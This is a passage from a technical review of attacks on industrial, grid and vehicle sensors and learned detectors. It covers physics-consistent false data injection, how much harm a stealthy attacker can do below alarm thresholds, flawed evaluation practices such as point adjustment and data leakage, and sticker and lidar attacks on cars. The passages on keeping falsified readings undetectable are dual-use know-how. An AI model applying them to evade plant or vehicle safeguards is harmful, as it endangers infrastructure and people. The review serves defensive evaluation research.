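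The rules may be weakest against small changes to sensor readings alone, which Jia and colleagues didn't test them on. They note that the rules depend mainly on the states of pumps and valves, and that small changes to sensors won't affect the outcome. If so, the 1% change to sensors that hid almost half of the attack records from the detector would probably pass most of the rules without any search. Jia and colleagues also had no rule checker for WADI and did not examine whether any of these attacks could damage a plant.

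### How physical laws limit false readings

The protection that a physical law provides can be calculated. Consider a tank with one inlet and one outlet. Over any interval,

area × change in level = inflow − outflow.

An attacker who falsifies only the level breaks this equation, because the two flow meters show how much the level should have changed. If the attacker also controls the inflow meter, the false level and false inflow can agree with each other and with the true outflow. In general, let G be a matrix of linear physical relationships, so that normal readings x satisfy Gx = 0. A change d stays hidden from this check if

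Gd = 0, with d = 0 for every sensor the attacker doesn't control.

If the attacker controls k sensors, and the physical relationships place m independent restrictions on their readings, the attacker can choose k − m quantities freely. In the tank example, m is 1, so the attacker can choose no quantities freely by falsifying one reading, one by falsifying two, and two by falsifying three. Classic false data injection follows the same logic, since the vectors Hc are exactly the changes that satisfy the linearised grid equations. A true reading from a sensor out of the attacker's reach can add a restriction, which may be lost if that sensor is compromised.

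Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured this effect in an unusual setting, the street counters that record pedestrians in Melbourne. Their model estimates how many people walk along every street, including those without counters, and can use the law that people who enter a junction must also leave it, apart from those who go into buildings or stations. They define the attack margin as

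1 − (worst error with the law) / (worst error without it),

where the worst error is the largest that an attacker with full knowledge of the model can cause without an alarm. With one compromised counter the margin was 0.54, so the law removed about half of the attacker's power. With a third of the counters compromised it was 0.19. A version that linked streets by distance instead of by their actual connections reached only 0.09, which suggests that the benefit comes from the law itself. The counters cover little more than 1% of the city's walkable streets. Power grids and treatment plants usually have more measurements for their size, so the law might help more there, but nobody should transfer the numbers directly.

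Missing measurements are a problem in water networks too. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a program that searches plant data for physical rules. On WADI, it found seven reliable links involving pumps and valves but no usable mass balance. A mass balance can't be checked if one of its terms is unknown, and nobody meters how much water consumers draw. Only 3 of the 14 labelled attacks in the paper's version of the data broke enough of the rules it found to count as covered.

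Rules about single sensors add less, because a capable attacker can keep every altered signal within its normal range, as *PIA* (2026) assumes. *PIA* proposes a detector that uses physical laws and control rules linking several signals. A language model writes the detector's code from the plant's documentation, and tools check its false-alarm rate on normal data. Detailed checks could then take much less work to produce, but they would still be limited to what the plant's existing meters measure.

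### Attacks that obey the physics

Physical checks can reject readings that contradict one another, but not false readings that are consistent. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tests such readings on a 14-node grid. The attacker picks a false state of the grid and recalculates the altered measurements from the power-flow equations, so every set of readings describes a state the grid could be in. The paper contrasts this with editing a detector's inputs directly, which it treats as a way to bound the possible damage and not as something an intruder could necessarily do.

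Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They simulated a 300-node grid with sensors at 87 nodes and tested eight kinds of attack against ten learned detectors. Three of the detectors were physics-informed, meaning they also received measures of how well the readings fitted the grid's equations. They trained all ten on examples of every attack and set thresholds that allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal data.

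| Attack | Evasion of an ordinary graph-based detector | Evasion of its physics-informed version |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 89.75% | 5.07% |
| Gradient-based changes | 90.02% | 11.78% |

These large improvements support the case for physical checks more clearly than anything in the water experiments, but they apply to attackers who ignore the physics. The eighth attack learns approximate relationships between power and voltage from past readings of the compromised sensors, and keeps its changes close to them. It evaded the strongest physics-informed detector 73.80% of the time. An attack that looked exactly like normal data would have evaded it about 95% of the time, so the detector retained limited ability to recognise this one.

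The conventional residual tests did no better, and the attack evaded two versions of them in 83% and 86% of cases. The attack needed no map of the grid or information about the detectors. Even with only 9 of the 87 sensor sites compromised, it evaded the ten detectors 82% of the time on average. Across all levels of access, the false readings caused errors in estimated demand at individual nodes that added up to about 22% of total demand. The attack's success against the residual tests is more worrying because the relationships it learns are approximate and don't guarantee consistency with the full equations. However, the attack was tested offline in a simulation, where no operator could question the readings.

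Similar results exist for water networks. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), by Albustami and Taha, studies attacks on their hydraulics. According to a summary by Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues, attacks that are consistent with the conservation of water can persist for long periods, and the attacker needs to know only about the area around the targeted sensors. Attackers can also evade a detector by corrupting the data it learns from. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that good performance on clean data didn't protect eleven SWaT detectors from such corruption.

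### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

If a sufficiently informed attacker can always stay below the alarm threshold, the detection rate for that attacker is zero whichever detector the plant uses. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, therefore propose measuring how much damage the attacker can do while undetected. For each detector, they plot the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A good detector keeps the deviation small without frequent false alarms.

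The measure shows why it matters whether a detector adds up its errors. Suppose a model predicts a tank's level from the last reported level. A detector that judges each step separately, with a threshold of 1 centimetre, allows the reported level to drift by up to 1 centimetre per step, or 60 centimetres in 60 steps. Now take a detector that keeps the running total S, with an allowance b of 0.2 and a threshold τ of 2 centimetres. The most that an undetected attacker can gain in n steps is

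τ + nb = 2 + 60 × 0.2 = 14 centimetres.

The attack still goes undetected, but it takes over four times as long to do the same harm. Urbina and colleagues found that most earlier work had judged each step separately.

They confirmed the difference on a tank in a water-treatment testbed. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a gap of 0.3 metres. In 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the detector without a running total allowed the tank to overflow unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The detector with a running total prevented an overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

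That rate may be tolerable for one tank. A plant with 20 such detectors would have a false alarm every eight or nine minutes, if the alarms occurred independently, and staff might start to ignore them. The estimate is also rough, because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

The acidity of the water at the same plant was harder to protect. A pump doses the water with acid, and a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes and pipes. With the most accurate of three physical models, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, compared with less than three minutes with the other two. No model could stop an attacker who had enough time, so the better model only added a delay. That delay helps the operators only if something else reveals the attack before it ends.

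These results help explain why constant readings defeated the single-sensor forecaster that Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt from this same 2016 study. Urbina and colleagues had already found that models limit an attacker better when they also use the control commands than when they forecast a sensor's readings from its own past. They could easily have missed this weakness if they had judged the forecaster only by its detection rate on ordinary attacks. In their first trials, the detection rate for simple attacks on the pH stage was 100%.

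### Safeguards that don't use the altered data

Every check described so far relies on readings that the attacker may have changed, so its value depends on where those readings come from. The intruder in the experiments by Erba and colleagues alters data after it leaves the controllers. A rule checker running inside a controller would still receive the true readings and could raise an alarm, unless the intruder had also taken over the controller. The insider assumed by Jia and colleagues alters data before it reaches the controllers, so the rule checker and the learned detector receive the same false readings and are much less independent than they appear in a diagram of the plant.

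An independent measurement avoids this problem. Erba and Tippenhauer compare a replay attack to playing old footage from a security camera in a public place. Anyone who can see the weather outside may notice that it doesn't match the footage. In a plant, the independent measurement could come from a second level sensor on a separate network, or from a worker who looks into the tank. It has to cover the quantity under attack, and an attacker who knows about it may target a different quantity.

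Safe fallback has a different problem, because someone or something has to start it. The water utilities that switched to manual operation in July 2026 knew they had a problem because the attackers had locked some operators out, but a concealed attack gives no such signal. Some protections work without a signal. For example, the testbed used by Urbina and colleagues has a drainage system that carries away the water when a tank overflows, whatever the level sensor reports. But drainage can't protect the membranes and pipes from acid, because the acid damages them while the water is still inside the plant.

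## Whether the gap between clean and attacked accuracy is measured soundly

The gap between clean and attacked accuracy can be wrong if either measurement is wrong. A clean score is too high if the test cases resemble the training data more closely than future inputs will. An attacked score is too low if the test counts correct answers as errors, and too high if the attack was weak. *GAN-GRID* (Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of a model that predicts grid stability fell from 99.9% to about 1% under attack. Several of these problems may affect those figures.

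### How GAN-GRID attacked two stability predictors

Efatinasab and colleagues used the 60,000-row version of the simulated four-node grid dataset. They attacked two models, an LSTM network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Three of their attacks need gradients, which decision trees don't readily provide, so they ran those three only on the LSTM.

| Inputs | LSTM accuracy | XGBoost accuracy |
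|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test data | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 0.383 | – |
| Basic iterative method (many steps) | 0.382 | – |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.381 | – |
| Best of up to 50 random changes | 0.497 | 0.038 |
| Generated inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All but the last attack altered genuine test data, with strengths from 0.05 to 0.50 on normalised features. No strength is given for the summary figures. If the features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in the same group's later work, an attacker at strength 0.50 could shift every reaction time by about 1.4 seconds and every elasticity coefficient by about 0.14. Each shift is roughly a seventh of the feature's range.

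The last row is the attack named in the paper's title. A generator network turns random numbers into artificial grid data. The attacker submits these data to the stability predictor, sees whether the answer is "stable", and adjusts the generator accordingly. The attacker needs no real grid data or knowledge of the model's internals, but must be able to submit complete inputs and read the answers. At one batch of data every 16 seconds, the generator needed about 60 batches (roughly 16 minutes) to succeed against the LSTM and 20 (roughly 6 minutes) against XGBoost. Afterwards, both models labelled 99% of the generated inputs stable. An operator watching the predictor during training would presumably have seen a run of unexplained "unstable" warnings.

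### What counts as a successful attack

The 0.01 in the last row is the share of generated inputs that the models did not label stable. It is not an accuracy in the usual sense, because the inputs come without correct labels. Listing it as accuracy assumes that every generated input describes an unstable grid. Efatinasab and colleagues did not check this, although they could have solved the equation behind the dataset for each input, as Arzamasov did for the original 10,000 cases.

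Some of the generated grids may really be stable. Efatinasab and colleagues found that the most influential features, mainly reaction times and elasticity coefficients, tended to be smaller in the generated inputs than in the real data. They consider this dangerous because distorted values could lead an operator to underestimate demand. But quick reactions and weak responses to price tend to make this grid stable. Schäfer and colleagues found that delayed reactions set off a growing resonance only if the elasticity coefficient exceeds the damping constant, which is 0.1 throughout the dataset. The generator may therefore have learned to generate stable grids, in which case the predictor classified them correctly.

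By the same measure, simply replaying a record from a stable period would count as a success slightly more often than using the generator. The LSTM made errors on about 0.1% of the test data. Even if all of those errors fell on the 36% of cases that are stable, it would still label 99.7% of stable records as stable. The attacker in *GAN-GRID* has no access to the grid's own data, but could replay one of the thousands of stable records in the public dataset.

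It is also unclear whether the generated inputs describe possible grids. In every case in the dataset, the producer's power equals the total consumption. Nothing makes a generator that chooses all 12 numbers freely keep this balance unless the predictor happens to penalise violations. Without that penalty, a one-line check would reject the forged data before they reached the predictor.

Efatinasab and colleagues rightly warn that an attacker who can replace all the inputs can hide an existing instability. However, such an attacker could mislead any predictor, including a perfect one, so the 99% success rate is weak evidence about these two models in particular.

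### When an attack changes the correct answer

When an attack alters genuine data, the known label of the original case may no longer be right, depending on whether the attacker falsified a reading or changed the grid itself.

Suppose all four participants have the same reaction time τ and an elasticity coefficient γ of 0.25, and each consumer draws a power of 1. This grid loses stability through a slow swing in which all four frequencies rise and fall together, so the flows along the lines play no part. The swing grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where

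λ² + αλ + (γ/T)(e^(−λτ) − e^(−λ(τ+T))) = 0.

With the dataset's damping (α = 0.1) and averaging time (T = 2 seconds), the swing starts to grow when the delay τ exceeds about 7.8 seconds, where its period is about 28 seconds. For the same grid, Schäfer and colleagues give the critical delay as about 8 seconds in a figure and about 8.7 seconds in their text.

The table shows two attacks near this boundary, both small enough for a strength of 0.50.

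| Case | Real reaction time | Value the predictor receives | Correct label | Answer of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grid, no attack | 8.5 s | 8.5 s | Unstable | Unstable |
| Slow grid, falsified reading | 8.5 s | 7.2 s | Unstable | Stable |
| Faster grid, no attack | 7.2 s | 7.2 s | Stable | Stable |
| Faster grid, changed parameter | 8.5 s | 8.5 s | Unstable | Unstable |

When the reading is falsified, the participants still take 8.5 seconds to react and the grid is still unstable. The original label is still correct, and a predictor that answers "stable" has made a dangerous mistake. But a program that solved the equation exactly would make the same mistake, because the fault is in the falsified data, and retraining the predictor would not fix it.

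When the parameter itself is changed, someone has tampered with the participants' equipment so that it actually reacts more slowly. The predictor receives the true value, and "unstable" is the right answer. A test that keeps the original label would count that answer as an error and credit a predictor that missed a real instability.

The threat model in *GAN-GRID* is mostly about false data, so keeping the original labels is defensible. However, the resulting accuracy still combines errors caused by false data with errors caused by weaknesses in the model. A fairer test of the model would, for example, change the reported reaction time from 8.5 to 8.2 seconds. Both values describe an unstable grid, so a switch to "stable" would show a weakness in the model.

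Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by recalculating the label for the altered input. Let g be the label that the equation gives, f the model's answer, x the true case and x′ the falsified one. A wrong answer f(x′) ≠ g(x) comes from

- the data, if g(x′) ≠ g(x), since the falsified input describes a grid of the other class
- the model, if g(x′) = g(x).

At high attack strengths, many errors could come from the data rather than the model. A strength of 0.50 allows γ to rise from 0.25 to 0.39, which lowers the critical reaction time from 7.8 seconds to about 4. At a strength of 0.05, γ can rise only to about 0.26, which lowers the critical time to about 7.1 seconds. Results at low strengths are therefore much better evidence about the model.

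The problem is milder for predictors that use measurements, such as the voltage-stability models, because the simulation has already determined whether the grid recovered, and falsified voltages can't change that. But Song and colleagues allowed changes twice as large as the margin within which they count a voltage as recovered, so even a perfect predictor might have made some of the same errors when given the altered voltages.

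### Attacks that look weaker or stronger than they are

The three gradient attacks on the LSTM gave almost identical results, which is odd because repeating the gradient step many times should normally do more damage than taking it once. One possible explanation is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead the attacker to the model's errors. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* describes a clear example in a random forest that detects attacks on a grid. Projected gradient descent, computed on a substitute network, reduced the forest's score from 0.96 to 0.80, no better than a random search, which reduced it to 0.79. An attack that queried the forest directly reduced it to 0.67. If something similar happened in *GAN-GRID*, the LSTM's true robust accuracy is below 38%.

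Alternatively, the attacks may have pushed nearly every answer toward the same class. A model that always answered "stable" would score 36.2% on these data, close to the 38% that Efatinasab and colleagues measured. All its errors would be missed instabilities, which are more dangerous than false alarms. Separate accuracies for stable and unstable cases would show whether this happened, but the researchers report only overall accuracy.

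The random-noise results measure how each model holds up against an attacker who searches by trial and error, so they are weak evidence of how it would cope with a worn sensor. Studies usually include noise to show that a model tolerates ordinary sensor errors, but Efatinasab and colleagues tried up to 50 random changes on each input and kept one that worked. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 3.8%. If every input were equally easy to flip, a success rate of about 6% per try would be enough to produce that fall, and 1.4% per try would be enough for the LSTM's.

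### Whether the clean score is too high

The clean accuracy of 99.9% also has problems, the first being how Efatinasab and colleagues arranged the data. They cut the rows into windows of 16, as if the rows were successive readings from one grid, and chose an LSTM to capture possible causal relationships between data points. But Arzamasov simulated each case separately, so the order of the rows contains no information about how a grid develops over time. One row may describe consumers who react within a second, and the next may describe consumers who take nine seconds.

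The windows also overlap by half, so nearly every row appears in two of them. Efatinasab and colleagues used 75% of the data for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they split the data before or after cutting it into windows. If they split the rows first, the training and test windows would share no rows. If they cut the windows first and then assigned them at random, about 94% of test windows would share rows with at least one training window, and about 56% would have every row in the training data.

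The paper also doesn't explain how the symmetric copies among the 60,000 rows were handled. As in other studies that use these rows, a random split would leave a copy of almost every test row in the training data. Subramanian and Stonier used only the 10,000 originals and had an error rate of about 3%, compared with about 0.1% for the LSTM. Some of that difference may come from the LSTM being a better model. Retraining it with all six copies of each case on the same side of the split would show how much comes from the copies.

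The same group's next study, *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* (Efatinasab, Brighente and colleagues, 2025), raises further doubts about how to interpret the scores. Its abstract refers to a "real-world dataset", but the study uses the same simulated grid. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably conclude that the method had worked on measurements from a real grid.

The model learns only from stable cases, so the test set contains all the unstable cases and a tenth of the stable ones. About 95% of the test cases are therefore unstable, and a model that always answered "unstable" would score about 95%. The reported accuracy is 91.8% for the basic model and 98.1% after adversarial training. These figures don't appear to be comparable, because the first matches a simple average of the accuracies for the two classes and the second matches an average weighted by class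 size. With the simple average for both, accuracy rises from about 92% to 95%.

The study also reverses the scoring rule of *GAN-GRID*. It counts the model as correct on any attacked input it labels unstable, and by this measure the model scored 98.9% against white-box attacks. A program that always answered "unstable" would score 100%. Efatinasab and colleagues argue that the label usefully warns the operator, which may be true. But many of the attacked inputs began as stable cases, and falsifying a reading doesn't change the state of the grid.

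### How much the choice of test data matters

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* measures how far such choices can inflate a clean score. In this paper, Hoque and colleagues cut recordings of electrical measurements and network traffic into 1,529 half-second windows, each showing either normal operation or one of five attacks. They used a random forest to classify the windows and evaluated it in four ways, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

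| How the test data were chosen | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Windows shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Training on earlier data, testing on the next block, from eight starting points | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75% of each recording, testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Neighbouring windows are very similar, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test windows into the training data. Keeping blocks of time together removes most of this leakage and lowers the score by 0.03. The larger falls come from drift, the gradual change in conditions between the earlier and later parts of a recording. Across the eight starting points, the score ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so a single split could have been misleading.

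The effect extended beyond random forests. All five types of model that Hoque and colleagues compared scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower on the eight chronological tests than on shuffled data. The model that made most use of the sequence of windows had the highest shuffled score, 0.99, and the largest fall, to 0.87. In the chronological tests, the four non-linear models scored within 0.03 of one another. The differences between their shuffled scores were smaller than the error in the method, so those scores were not a sound basis for choosing between them.

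Even the chronological scores may be too high. Each type of attack comes from a separate recording, so a model can identify the recording session instead of the attack. The two most influential features were the number of network packets and their total size, which could easily differ between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attack. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores on these recordings as an upper limit.

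Testing on the last quarter of each recording, where the data had drifted, reduced the score from 0.96 to 0.80, the same drop that projected gradient descent caused. A study that compares a clean score from shuffled data with the performance of a model in use could therefore mistake ordinary drift for an attack.

However, a large gap remained when the measurement was sound. In a separate experiment on a simulated 14-node grid, the attacker could only create readings that satisfied the linearised grid equations. In the stricter version, the attacker also had to keep a fixed error in one chosen state variable, so it could not evade the detector by changing almost nothing. The detector had a clean macro-F1 of 0.89, but its recall on these attacks fell to 0.26. Because the readings are false by construction, their correct label is not in doubt. This makes the result better evidence of a weak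 model than the 99% in *GAN-GRID*.

### A scoring rule that rewards random alarms

Scores for water-plant detectors have another weakness, a rule called point adjustment. An attack on a plant lasts for many readings, and if a detector raises an alarm at any one of them, the rule counts them all as detected. The reasoning is that a single alarm may be enough to bring an operator to the scene.

The trouble is that a long attack gives even a random detector many chances. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 1% of readings at random, each attack lasts 500 readings, and attacks make up 12% of the data. The chance of at least one alarm during an attack is

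1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Point adjustment therefore raises recall from 1% to about 99%. Each false alarm still counts as only one reading, so precision rises from 12% to about 93% and F1 from about 0.02 to 0.96.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) confirmed this on real benchmarks in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They compared seven published detectors with random scores and a small, untrained neural network. GDN, which learns relationships between sensors, was the best of the seven on both water datasets.

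| Detector | SWaT, adjusted F1 | SWaT, plain F1 | WADI, adjusted F1 | WADI, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat every published detector on both plants. Without it, their F1 is about what a detector would get by raising an alarm on every reading. The untrained network beat six of the seven published detectors on WADI even without point adjustment, apparently because large sensor values alone reveal many of the attacks. All these figures use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance.

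Point adjustment can distort the attacked score as well. Suppose a detector flags 300 of the 500 readings in an attack, and an intruder then hides the attack so well that the detector flags only the last reading. Plain recall falls from 60% to 0.2%, but adjusted recall is 100% both times. The published gap would be zero, even though the only remaining alarm comes as the attack ends.

Kim and colleagues proposed a compromise called PA%K, which credits a whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of its readings. Averaged over all values of K on SWaT, a trained network scored 0.88, while randomly generated scores got 0.41. Researchers have since proposed other replacements, but the old rule is still used. *Position* (2024), a critique of the field, calls it "flawed and commonly used", and *DARTs* (2025) still applied it to all its results on SWaT and WADI.

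The newer measures are better, but researchers can still inflate some of them by running a detector repeatedly and reporting the best result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on 250 data series and counted how often a detector with no skill came within 10% of the best real one. On affiliation-F1, a single random attempt came that close on 11% of the series, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 98%. For measures based on the area under the precision-recall curve, the share rose only from 2% to 8%. Lyu recommends these measures and asks researchers to state how many runs they tried. The same disclosure would help readers interpret the best-of-50 noise in *GAN-GRID*.

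### What a sound report of the gap would contain

A study that reports both scores should give enough detail for a reader to tell what caused the difference between them:

- The source of the data, and whether they are simulated. Copies of a case, overlapping windows and neighbouring moments should stay on the same side of the split. For recorded data, the test period should come after the training period.
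- The score of a trivial rule, such as always answering "unstable", and separate results for each class. Detectors also need their false-alarm rate and the delay before the first alarm.
- The size of the attack in physical units, such as seconds or volts, with results at several sizes. The study should list the inputs the attacker can change and the number of tries allowed per input.
- The correct label after the attack, and whether the attacker has falsified readings or changed the grid.
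- Simple comparisons under the same limits, including a single random change, a replayed record and an attack designed for the model in question.
- The spread of both scores over repeated splits and training runs.

A researcher could easily do all of this with the four-node dataset, except a chronological test, which makes no sense for independent cases. They could train on the 10,000 original cases one row at a time, then falsify only the reaction times of the unstable test cases, by at most 0.14 seconds. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases and the model labels 400 of them stable after the attack, compared with 30 before. Solving the equation for the altered inputs might show that 90 of the 400 now describe stable grids. The other 310 would be the model's errors, and the researcher could fairly compare them with the original 30.

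## Whether fooled sensors and controllers cause physical harm

A model error may do no damage, because physical systems take time to respond and their controllers keep receiving new readings. A controller can correct the mistake it makes after a single false reading, but if the false readings continue, its corrections push the system the wrong way.

Suppose a car measures its distance from the centre of the lane ten times a second, and steers to remove a tenth of that distance before the next measurement. If y is the true offset in metres and b is the error an attacker adds to the reading, then

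yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − 0.1(yₖ + bₖ).

The table assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane, so a car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane can move 0.8 metres sideways before it touches the line.

| Error in the reading | Largest true offset | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m, in one reading | 0.10 m | The car is back within 1 cm of the centre 2.2 seconds later |
| 1 m, alternating left and right | 0.10 m | The car settles into a sway of about 5 cm |
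| 0.5 m, in every reading | 0.50 m | The car stays in its lane, off centre |
| 1 m, in every reading | 1.00 m | The car touches the line after 1.6 seconds |

If the error in the car's measured offset from the lane centre is constant, the car settles where the reading is zero. Its own data then show it as centred, and its true offset is never larger than the error. An error in a rate of change can produce an offset that keeps growing. If the car loses sight of the markings and holds its heading, a heading error of one degree at 20 metres per second moves it 0.35 metres sideways every second, and it touches the line after 2.3 seconds.

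An object that stays in view can cause a lasting error of this kind. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which a patch on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

Feedback doesn't help when new readings arrive too late to reverse an action. The protective relays that Saber and colleagues attacked disconnect a line within a fraction of a second, so one successful deception is enough to cause a disconnection.

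### Stop signs in simulation and in cars on sale

Early studies of attacks on driving models usually measured only the model's output. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered innocuous signs, such as adverts and logos, so that a recognition system classified them as traffic signs. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) criticized typical attacks for measuring only prediction error, on a still image or a fixed set of views, and called for attacks that caused a crash or a lane violation. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explained that the difference matters because a car fooled in one frame can correct itself in the next.

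In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks on stop-sign detection make a self-driving car run the sign. They printed altered signs from three published attacks, filmed them from a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four object detectors missed them. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and discarded its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The most effective attack succeeded 71.2% of the time against the detector alone. At 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed, no attack made the car run a stop sign.

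The cars stopped because the attacks failed while the cars were still far enough away to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance was about 15 metres. In one test, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracking software had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It equals the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 metres this detector missed even the unaltered sign every time. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66.4% for the unaltered sign, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

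An attacker who understands the whole system can cause many more violations. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the sign's apparent size at each distance and for the car's braking, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. Their simulation may understate the danger, because it discarded each detection independently of the others. In real driving, misses could come in long runs, which would delay the car's response more than scattered misses.

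Commercial cars are a harder target, because outsiders can't inspect their software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the largest test so far, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which was published at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States, and used stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed-limit signs from them. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available types of detector.

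Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 failed every time. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested transfer between academic models. One of the attacks had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four cars in this test.

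Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack works at each with a probability of 90%, independently. The sign then stays hidden with a probability of only

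0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that create a false sign, making them more likely to succeed because one detection is enough. If the car has a 10% chance of detecting the false sign at each of ten independent moments, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because every attack also failed on the one car without it, and both successful attacks were on a car that has it. The manufacturers' models may differ too much from the academic ones for most of these stickers to transfer.

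These are the only results here from several products on sale, but they do not show physical harm. The test measured whether the car displayed the sign correctly, and all the driving was at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before the sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. The cars had far more time to detect the sign than they would in traffic, which makes hiding it harder.

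### Lidar and analogue sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and produces a cloud of points that a model searches for cars and pedestrians. In the first attacks, the attacker shone a laser at the sensor to add false points, so that the model detected an object that wasn't there. A phantom object might cause unnecessary braking, but hiding a real one could lead to a collision.

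*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) proposed making some of an object's points appear further away than they are, so that the detector no longer recognises the object. It assumes an attacker with a device in the sensor's line of sight who can falsify up to 200 points within an angle of 10 degrees. *You Can't See Me* (2022) also aimed to hide real obstacles from complete driving systems.

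Changes in the sensors have since altered which attacks work. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, explains that newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable fingerprint, which hinders attackers who have to synchronise false reflections with the sensor. But researchers have found ways to remove objects from a lidar's data without synchronisation, so newer sensors may be more or less vulnerable than results from older ones suggest.

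*ATLAS* (2026) provides data for testing detectors against these newer attacks. It applies 12 variants of simulated interference to recordings of 195 real drives, each about 20 seconds long, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. Some variants add a phantom object, while others remove points across a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. The benchmark also models how an attack begins and builds up, which matters for detectors that combine several frames. But a recorded car can't brake or swerve in response to a detector's mistake, so the benchmark can show that a detector failed to detect a pedestrian but not whether the car would have hit anyone.

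An attacker can disturb many sensors besides lidar before their signals become digital. *You Can't See Me* also lists attacks on radar, ultrasonic sensors and microphones built on silicon chips. All of these sensors turn a physical signal such as sound or radio waves into a voltage, and a strong enough false signal can change that voltage. Encrypting the link from sensor to controller doesn't protect against this, because the value is already false when the sensor encrypts it. The attacker needs to get close to the equipment but doesn't need to break into the network. A steady shift in one direction is more dangerous than a burst of interference that only adds noise. Such noise resembles the alternating errors in the lane example and should have little effect on a well-damped system.

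### Altering what a controller observes

An attack on a learned controller must account for feedback. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) provides the usual formal description, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a true state s, but the attacker makes the controller observe a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within the sensors' margin of error. The policy π chooses an action a based on ŝ, but the system's next true state depends on s and a.

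If the attacker always makes the most harmful choice, the value of being in state s, meaning the reward the controller can expect from then on, is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The false state ŝ appears only in the policy. It doesn't affect p, because a false reading doesn't change how the physical system responds to a given action.

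An older framework, the robust Markov decision process, covers changes to the world itself. The controller observes s correctly, so the policy term is π(a | s), and the minimum is over the possible values of p. Ice on the car's road or a capacitor secretly disconnected from a grid belongs to this framework, while a false lane or voltage reading belongs to the first. A controller trained to cope with ice won't necessarily cope with false readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that researchers use the term "robust reinforcement learning" for both problems, so the term alone doesn't show which one a study tested.

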